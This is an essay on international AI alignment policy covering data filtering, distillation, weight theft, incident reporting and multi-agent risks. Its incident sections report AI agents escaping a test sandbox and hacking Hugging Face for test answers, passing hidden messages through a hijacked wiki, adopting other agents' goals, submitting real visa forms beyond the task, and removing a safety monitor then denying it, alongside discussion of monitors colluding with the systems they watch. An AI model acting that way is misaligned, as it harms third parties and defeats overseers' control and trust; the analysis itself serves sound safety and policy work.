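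O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning the dangerous material. They removed texts related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. Their strongest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training data. In the last phase of training, a gentler version used a small AI model to identify flagged documents that were harmless and keep them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

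The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. They also did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

Even retraining on harmless text can remove a safeguard. When the researchers trained their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, a safeguard added late in training quickly stopped working, while models with filtered training data still lacked the knowledge that had been removed. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own business could therefore make it dangerous by accident.

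These results have limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and a determined group could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the research dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to create. Filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. The models were small, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless biology, so frontier models may behave differently.

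For alignment, the most important limit of filtering training data is that it can't delete or lock in traits such as honesty and obedience. It can remove facts about a virus because they appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. In other teams' experiments, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering can therefore limit the damage a misaligned model could do, but no comparable method keeps an aligned model aligned after someone retrains it.

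### What does distillation pass on?

A competitor can distil a model by sending it many requests, collecting the answers and training another model to give similar ones. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers an attempt successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to improve a model's performance on demanding tasks in coding, hacking or biology.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case involving its most capable class of models was a distillation case. Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). These are a company's accusations against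 its competitors, and they don't show how much of the competitors' progress came from copying.

Anthropic tries to make its models' outputs less useful for training other models. It shows users summaries of a model's reasoning, and a smaller model rewrites much of the text between an agent's actions. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust".

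If companies hide the full chain of thought from everyone to stop copying, they also make alignment research harder, because outside evaluators will need special access to see it.

A competitor that distils a model chooses which behaviour to copy. If it wants programming skill, it will collect solved programming tasks and few refusals, so its model may learn to program without learning when to refuse or admit a mistake. The original developer's alignment work carries over only if it shows in the collected answers and the competitor keeps it.

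Some traits can also spread through answers that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students also became misaligned when they learned from a misaligned teacher's numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

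The effect disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models (models before their final training). A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters:

- The teacher starts from the same weights as the student and acquires its trait through a small change in those weights, Δ.
- On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about *J*Δ, where *J* measures how sensitive the output is to each weight.
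- When the student takes one small step towards copying the teacher's output, its weights change by about η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the size of the step.
- The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|², which is never negative.

In this approximation, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different weights, their values of *J* differ and the guarantee no longer holds.

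A Chinese laboratory that trains its own base model and distils an American one would probably not pick up the American model's hidden traits through distillation, though it could still copy visible faults. The risk is greater if many companies build on the same open-weight model and train on one another's outputs. A hidden fault in one company's version could then spread to the others, and filtering the training text might not stop it. Thieves who distil a stolen model into another copy of the same model would face the same risk.

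### How do leaks affect lead time?

A leading developer can use its lead for safety work only while it has one. The AI 2040 team's alignment roadmap considers what would happen if Chinese progress came mostly from leaked American models and methods. Slowing down early would then hardly reduce American companies' lead, because their rivals would slow down too. The Americans could match China's pace and use the extra time for safety work.

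Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead, both sides normally progress at the same speed, and leaks account for a share λ of the rival's progress. If the leader pauses and the rival has already used everything that leaked, the rival continues at only 1 − λ of its normal speed. The leader can then pause for

*L*/(1 − λ)

months before the rival catches up. But the pause could end much sooner if someone steals the leader's newest weights. The table assumes a lead of six months and a 5% chance of such a theft each month.

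| Share of rival's progress from leaks (λ) | Longest possible pause | Chance of no theft during it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 74% |
| 50% | 12 months | 54% |
| 90% | 60 months | 5% |

These numbers are illustrative, since no one has publicly measured λ or the monthly risk. They show why a leader shouldn't count on a leak-dependent rival to make a long pause safe. Stopping the leaks would be better, because a rival that depends on them would still slow down, and the leader could take the same long pause with less risk of losing everything.

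A theft would do the most harm during the pause. A thief would get models that could do essentially all AI research, without the safety work the company had planned for the pause, and could immediately use them to build more capable ones. The thief would still need a lot of computing power to do this on a large scale.

Research ideas are harder to protect than weights. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company can watch for large transfers and limit them, but a researcher can explain a new training method in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times as much computing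 power to get the same result, but it could close this gap by learning the newer methods instead of buying more chips.

Protecting ideas from the most capable spies could also slow alignment research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say companies might have to divide their researchers into separate groups and restrict their travel and communication. Safety researchers would then find it harder to learn from one another's failures. AI 2040 avoids much of this problem by making the research public and securing only the weights, which it can do because its agreement also limits how fast countries develop AI.

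Open-weight models also limit a lead. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such models tended to be six to twelve months behind closed ones. The gap may have narrowed since. In August 2026 the blogger at ai.rud.is considered the openly available GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, but cited no test.

If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months, researchers have about six months to study a new dangerous ability before anyone can download a model that has it. A pause by closed developers wouldn't extend this period unless open-weight developers also held back.

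### Security under different international rules

Common security rules could reduce the threat of theft as well as spread the cost of defending against it. Anthropic argues that developers bound by a credible shared safety regime would need to protect their weights only from attackers outside it, not from each other. If the United States and China both joined and trusted the compliance checks, SL4 might be enough for a company that would otherwise need SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first released in 2026, is still in development, and countries could jointly adopt it or a simpler standard.

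How many companies the security rules cover matters as much as how strict the rules are, because a thief can choose the company with the weakest protection. Governments would also have to agree on whether the protection works. In AI 2040, developers become confident in January 2030 that they can prevent theft, and they then resume building more capable models. The AI Futures Project says this date could slip, but the plan depends somewhat on countries eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. It also lists how much capability a country could gain through distillation as a question for further research. Without good answers, stolen or copied models could supply a hidden project that breaks the treaty.

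Export controls between rival countries probably increase the number of attempted thefts and reduce the harm from each successful one. A country that can't buy enough advanced chips has more reason to steal weights and methods or to distil foreign models, but it can run fewer copies of a model it steals. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The controls may also make it harder for these countries to warn each other about attacks on their laboratories.

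Blocking one way of copying a model can push attackers towards another. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, according to ai.rud.is. A country that regulated only access to its models might therefore see more attempts to steal the weights. Partial coordination could help even between countries that don't trust each other much, for instance if their companies shared descriptions of attacks without revealing their defences.

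If governments promote open weights, foreign developers can download models they would otherwise have to steal. Another country can ban an open-weight model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Even the strictest safety law would have little effect on a model released under a looser one. Each group that retrained the model would become another developer whose alignment work had to succeed.

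Open release could also add to the pressure to race by shrinking the leader's lead, which leaves less room for safety in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But it could ease that pressure too, because a company has less to gain from arriving first if its rivals will soon give away something similar. Gan's model suggests that competition for this gain causes much of the racing. Neither model covers open release directly, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

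### The case for open weights

Openly releasing models helps alignment research because outside scientists can examine and alter a model's internal activity. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study how removing training data changes a model. The researchers who tested earlier safeguards also needed the weights to find out how easily those safeguards failed. If developers alone could do this work, the public would depend on them to report the weaknesses of their own products.

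Open weights also make power less concentrated. A country without a leading laboratory can run a model on its own computers, adapt it to its languages and keep using it if a foreign company or government withdraws access. This also helps alignment if everyone would otherwise depend on one company's model and be exposed to any undetected fault in it.

But researchers would still lack the training record unless the developer released that too. Findings about open models may not apply to more capable closed ones. And if researchers discover a serious fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it.

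The argument for openly releasing a model's weights is strongest when the model is well behind the frontier and its developer has filtered out the most dangerous knowledge. For frontier models, developers could let outside researchers work with the weights on secured computers. This would preserve much of the research benefit, and the developer could still withdraw a faulty model. But it would do little to spread power, because the developer or its government would still decide who gets access.

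## What is lost when AI failures are not reported across borders?

Tests before release can miss failures that are rare or need unusual conditions. If a failure occurs once in 50,000 agent runs, an institute that tests 1,000 runs has a 2% chance of seeing it. Companies and their customers run agents far more often, so some failures will first appear in real use. Alignment researchers can learn from these failures only if somebody notices and reports them.

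Suppose five jurisdictions each see 20,000 runs of similar agents. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1 in 50,000, the results are:

| | One jurisdiction | All five together |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 33% | 86% |
| Chance of at least two failures | 6% | 59% |

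Even if the five jurisdictions share nothing, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them sees the failure, but most of the others will never hear about it. Sharing also makes patterns easier to find. People can easily dismiss a single strange case, and without sharing there is only a 27% chance that any jurisdiction sees two.

This hypothetical example assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, the chance of finding at least one from pooled reports falls to 18%, which is lower than the chance for a single jurisdiction that notices every failure. Sharing reports therefore can't make up for poor monitoring.

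In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to each other. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered the takeover after all the monitoring in place had missed it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

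The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, agents began leaving each other messages and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
| 27 June – 7 July | An alert led staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue. After an outage, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing | OpenAI's security staff, and the maker of the affected software, which OpenAI told about a flaw |
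| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full report, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent one | Everyone, in much more detail |

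Eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation in late May and the public announcement. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, so a law requiring them to report known dangers might not have helped. A duty to report near misses might have helped, because it would have given staff a reason to investigate the June alert more fully.

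Other developers could learn several things from the incident without knowing how the agents broke in:

- *Impossible tasks can be dangerous.* OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Developers can look for such tasks and reward models for stopping when they can't finish.
- *Internal tests need monitoring too.* OpenAI already used AI to monitor many models' chains of thought, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has improved them since, with the benefit of hindsight, so this doesn't show that the monitors it had in July would have done so.
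- *Agents can adopt each other's goals.* One agent recognised that it shouldn't attack a real company, but carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time would have missed this.

The announcement also led other companies to look for similar problems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers quickly found incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Anthropic and Meta reported breakouts within days, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

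*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Some of OpenAI's agents had also started looking for a way out when they couldn't open a file they needed. Together, the two companies' reports suggest that a broken task can lead an agent outside its permitted limits, which would be much harder to see from either report alone.

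News of the Hugging Face incident reached other countries without a treaty. On 31 July, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, passed on OpenAI's findings in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). But this depended on the victim noticing the attack and the developer choosing to publish. If the agents had done something less visible, other countries might never have learned of it.

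### Who has to report what?

The EU requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also accept specific deadlines. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". The California State Assembly gives developers 15 days to report one, and New York gives them 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

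China's closest equivalent is a general rule for computer networks, the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, in force since November 2025.

| Rules | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Makers of such models that sign it | The AI Office | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
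| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | The state | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity measures | Network operators | For most, the provincial internet regulator | 4 hours for serious incidents |

The American definition leaves out much of what alignment researchers need. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may not know whether these conditions hold until someone investigates.

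California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry. A regulator can therefore hear about an incident without other developers learning anything that would help them align their models.

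The US federal government is developing its own process for reporting incidents. Hoefer reports that the White House told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process.

### One incident under several definitions

Imagine that an American company tests an unreleased model, which escapes onto the internet and copies private records from a hospital in Shanghai. The company finds out two days later. Nobody is injured.

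California and New York would probably not require a report. In the EU, the company could argue that it has no duty to report because, according to TNW, the AI Act's duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market. If the escaped agents had used a released model, the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches might apply.

In China, the hospital would have to report the theft within hours if it was serious enough. But it would report a cyberattack, since it wouldn't know that a misaligned model was responsible. Alignment researchers need both the Chinese authorities' record of the harm and the American company's record of the cause.

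Now suppose the agents also disrupt the hospital's computers, and the disruption injures a patient. California and New York would then require a report, because a developer's loss of control over its model had caused an injury. The cause and the lesson for alignment would be the same in both cases.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has proposed a common reporting format with 29 criteria. In its 2025 draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission aims to follow the OECD's framework wherever possible. The OECD also runs an online monitor of AI incidents. An AI-generated entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the break-in as an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure. The entry isn't the OECD's official view, but it shows how the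 same event can count as an incident in one system and fall below the threshold in another.

A common format would make reports easier to combine, but it wouldn't produce reports about events that national laws don't cover. Countries would also still need permission to share their reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. The article allows this sharing but doesn't require it.

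American states are more restrictive in some respects. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, so foreign researchers can't use that law to request them. Some state laws also limit how officials may share companies' assessments of the models they use internally. Arnold and Llerena object that information about surprising or deceptive behaviour is much less useful if it stays inside a state agency.

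### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese announcement called them "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The countries still have to agree on what counts as an incident. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (王智远, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, they hadn't settled who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, or whether one side can set the threshold alone. If each country decides for itself, either can keep an embarrassing failure secret by calling it minor.

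The U.S. and China were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. They intended it to cover serious incidents involving each country's models, and also planned to exchange good testing practices. There is no public record yet of its use by which to judge it.

王智远 suggests that a military near miss may have encouraged the agreement. According to a CNN report cited in the commentary, an AI chatbot used by American military analysts wrongly reported in spring 2026 that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. US forces prepared to board the ship, but a senior analyst recognised the mistake in time. Neither government has linked this event to the channel, so the connection is inferred from the order of events.

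An emergency channel could have helped prevent a conflict over the ship by letting one government tell the other that the attack was unintended. To prevent the next attack, alignment researchers and developers would also need to know what task the model had, what its safeguards were and what it did before anyone noticed. This information may take weeks to collect, as it did for OpenAI, and technical staff would need a way to exchange it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, argue for regular contact before a crisis, which could also give those staff a chance to agree on common terms.

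### Planning a response before the report arrives

Even if countries shared every report, they could still waste time deciding how to respond. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and include too little planning for a joint response by companies and governments. Companies tend to prepare too little for shared emergencies because each pays for its own preparation while everyone benefits.

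Mengesha proposes a public registry of possible emergencies. Companies, infrastructure operators and governments would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority running the registry would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Suppose one company reports that agents have escaped from a test. Its rivals might already have promised to search their own records within three days and pause similar tests until they finish. Without such promises, each might wait to see what the others do.

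Mengesha's argument is based partly on experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold for disaster was. Mengesha thinks AI developers have a similar problem, because they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and don't know how others would react.

The paper also cites international health rules, which require countries to report certain threats within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard way of classifying nuclear incidents. AI failures are harder to classify. For instance, a model might copy itself to another computer and then do nothing further.

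Nobody has tried Mengesha's registry. Companies have reasons to avoid precise promises that limit what they can do later, and an international version would also need an authority that rival governments trust. But countries could start with a few common scenarios and voluntary plans. Mengesha thinks openness about plans may improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments.

### Why companies and governments stay silent

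A company that reports a failure may give evidence against itself to regulators and opponents in court, while a rival that stays silent looks safer. This makes honest reporting part of the alignment tax, which developers would accept more easily if their rivals had to report too. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, though an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said tougher rules could also help the company by hindering its competitors.

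Governments can make reporting less risky for companies. The European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, and GovAI recommends testing "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. These arrangements should protect companies from being punished for reporting but still hold them responsible for any harm they caused. Otherwise, careless developers could escape responsibility by filing a report.

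One model is US aviation, where pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) study reporting in nine safety-critical industries and consider whether a regulator or another government agency should run such a system for AI.

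Anonymity would work less well for AI companies than for pilots. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed report could easily reveal which company it came from. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise their reports and combine several into one, but a company might have to wait a long time for enough similar cases. Employees could benefit more from anonymity than companies, because many people at a large developer might have written a given report.

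Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and some details of an incident could help attackers. Arnold and Llerena recommend clear confidentiality rules, and a short first notice followed by a fuller report if writing everything at once would delay the response. Different readers could then receive different details. The maker of a faulty program needs to know exactly how an agent got through it, whereas another AI developer may only need to know that the agent had an impossible task and nobody was monitoring it. Even from the developer's version, an attacker could learn that agents accept instructions from each other and try to exploit this.

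Military secrecy is harder to overcome because a government that reports a failed AI system may reveal what the system can do and where its forces use it. If the fault is in a commercial model that civilians also use, the government could warn others about it without describing the military operation. But other governments couldn't check whether the warning was complete.

Some companies already share information without being legally required to. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about security flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. How much they use it is unclear. OpenAI went further in September 2026 by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.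 These reports are useful evidence for researchers in any country, but OpenAI still chooses what to publish.

Developers also can't report failures they don't know about. Outsiders found the hijacked wiki, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. Once people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its maker may know nothing about its failures. The research centre CSET recommends giving the public an easy way to report incidents, and the law firm O'Melveny notes that SB 53 requires California to create one. If these reports also went to other countries' AI institutes, more people could look for the same behaviour in the models they test.

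## Is aligning many countries' AI systems a different problem from aligning one?

Researchers can learn from a failure abroad only if they agree that it was a failure. A chatbot that won't discuss a banned political movement is working properly in one country and faulty in another. Developers and users in different countries want different things from AI, so a system can be aligned with one group and not another.

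### Whose intentions count?

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. The version of 29 October 2026 centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, the companies that build products on a model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within the room that remains. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change.

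Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes a new section on oversight. The section requires a model to actively support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, and to report any evidence that it is misaligned. The model may warn users that they are making a mistake, but it shouldn't replace their decision with its own.

Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct should guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*).

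China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, legally binding since August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and they ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermine national unity.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Microsoft's draft code | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they cover | OpenAI's models | Microsoft's own models | AI services for the public in mainland China |
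| Who sets the limits | OpenAI | Microsoft | The government |
| Correction | The model supports correction and shutdown | The model never resists correction or shutdown | The provider stops illegal output, corrects the model and tells the authorities |
| A distinctive demand | Work out what people want beyond their literal words | Treat any violation of the code as a failure | Uphold core socialist values |

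All three authorities need models that accept correction and are honest with the people overseeing them, because nobody can enforce any other rule on a model that lies about what it did. Developers haven't achieved this yet. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin notes that a week before the update, the company disclosed a case in which an agent got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. No developer wants that behaviour, so a method that prevented it would be useful in every country.

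This agreement is limited, though, because a model has to accept correction from someone in particular. OpenAI and a Chinese regulator may both want a model that people can correct, but each wants to be the one who corrects it. Countries can share a method for making models correctable while still disagreeing about who should oversee them.

The requirements conflict most directly over honesty towards users. If someone asks a Chinese chatbot about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, the chatbot can admit that it won't discuss the subject, evade the question, or give a false answer. Only the first is honest. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee at least sets targets for refusals rather than for false answers. Under it, providers should assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model should refuse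 at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

Content rules could also have side effects on unrelated behaviour. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, normally produced seriously insecure code in 19% of tests. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow China's political rules might have accidentally caused the increase, but it didn't establish the cause. If the explanation is right, a developer that adapts a model to each country's rules has to test every version for changes in its other behaviour.

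Companies in the same country disagree too. Microsoft says its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare, while Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" about whether its Claude models could have moral status. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. A world with one set of laws would therefore still have several alignment targets.

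### Is it safer to share one method?

An advantage of different approaches is that they may not all fail together. Suppose five projects each have a 5% chance of producing a dangerously misaligned system. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 20%, and the chance of two or more is about 2.3%.

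If all five projects use the same method, and it either works for all of them or fails for all of them, both figures are 5%. In the intermediate case below, half of each project's risk comes from a fault that all five share.

| How the projects fail | At least one fails | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 23% | 2.3% |
| Half the risk is shared | 14% | 3.1% |
| All together | 5% | 5% |

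A shared method is much safer if a single failure would be fatal for the world, while independent methods are safer if the world can survive one failure but not two.

Whether countries should share one alignment method also depends on how good that method is. Five countries that pool their best researchers might get the risk of failure below 5%, but countries that settle on the first method acceptable to all of them might end up above it. If the world can't survive even one failure, a shared method that fails 20% of the time is still slightly better than five independent ones that each fail 5% of the time. If the world can survive one failure but not two, the shared method is better only if it fails less than 2.3% of the time.

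So far the world has recovered from alignment failures. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did limited damage, and people stopped them. But those agents couldn't build more capable successors by themselves or defend themselves against the rest of the world. A misaligned system that was far ahead of every other system might be able to do both, in which case the world couldn't recover from even one failure. A misaligned system with several aligned rivals of similar ability would be easier to contain, unless it found a weapon against which there was no good defence.

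This suggests that having a variety of methods is more useful now, while failures are survivable and researchers can compare which methods fail. A shared method becomes more attractive as systems approach the level at which a single failure could be impossible to recover from. By then, however, developers may have built their whole training process around their own method and find it hard to change.

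Full independence between countries' AI systems is unrealistic because developers train on much of the same internet text, read the same papers, hire each other's staff and sometimes copy each other's models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists similarity between systems, and the correlated failures that result, among the dangers of a world with many AI agents. Separate national rules might make systems a little less alike, for instance by requiring different training data. They wouldn't help if every country's developers used the same reinforcement learning method and it had a fault that nobody had noticed.

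The middle row of the table is therefore probably the closest to reality, though nobody has measured how much of the risk is shared. Real projects also differ in how careful they are. If all five have a 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 23%. If one of them has a 30% chance instead, that rises to 43%, so improving the least careful project can reduce the risk more than perfecting the other four.

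### What happens when aligned systems meet?

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, but many of these systems will have to deal with others that belong to different companies and governments. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways these interactions can go wrong. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, systems with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, systems cooperate where people don't want them to, such as in a market where companies should compete.

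AI systems can fail to coordinate even when none has bad intentions. For example, two delivery robots might approach each other on a narrow path. If one follows a British convention and moves to its left, while the other follows a French one and moves to its right, they will move to the same side and block the path, even though each would have passed every test in its own country. This kind of failure is the easiest for international rules to prevent, because neither side loses anything by agreeing on a standard.

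Conflict is harder because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning each agent with its owner doesn't prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge. As a simplified example, suppose two governments are in a dispute, and each has a perfectly loyal agent that can stand firm or yield.

- If one stands firm and the other yields, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1.
- If both yield, neither gains or loses anything.
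- If both stand firm, each loses 9.

If neither agent knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each stands firm one time in nine. At that rate, the other agent loses an average of 1/9 whether it stands firm or yields, so it can't do better by changing its behaviour. Both agents stand firm, and therefore clash, in one dispute out of 81, or about 1.2%. Over a hundred disputes, the chance of at least one clash reaches 71%, and fast agents may have many more disputes than human diplomats do.

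Better alignment wouldn't reduce these numbers, because both agents already do exactly what their governments want. An agreed convention about who yields in which situation would reduce them, and a rule that people must confirm any decision to stand firm might too. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar remedies, including keeping humans involved and limiting agents' ability to make commitments they can't take back. Such rules require rivals to cooperate, but much less than a limit on AI development would.

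Experiments have shown that collusion can arise without anyone planning it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program chose from 15 prices based only on the previous round's prices, and learned by trial and error which choices earned the most. Each unit cost 1 to produce. The price would have been about 1.47 under normal competition and about 1.92 under a monopoly.

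The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level and typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. They couldn't exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, in effect punishing the first for cheating, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The share of extra profit fell from 85% with two programs to 64% with three and 56% with four, so additional competitors weakened the collusion without ending it.

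These programs were far simpler than today's agents and needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. The result still matters for alignment because each program earned money for its owner, as intended, but at customers' expense, and testing either program alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

Collusion could also undermine alignment work directly. Developers increasingly use one AI system to monitor another, and this fails if the monitor cooperates with the system it is supposed to watch. In July, some of OpenAI's agents adopted goals from messages that other agents had left them, so copies of a model can influence each other in practice. A monitor from a different developer might be less likely to cooperate, but a developer using one would have to give a competitor's model access to its most sensitive work.

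### Would rivals adopt a solution?

The AI 2040 team's roadmap sketches four ways that one developer who solves alignment could keep others from building a misaligned superintelligence: share the solution, outpace its rivals, persuade governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. Sharing works if the solution takes few resources to use, because rivals would then want to adopt it, and there would be many aligned systems. If it takes a lot of resources, rivals in a hurry would refuse it and probably end up with misaligned systems, according to the roadmap.

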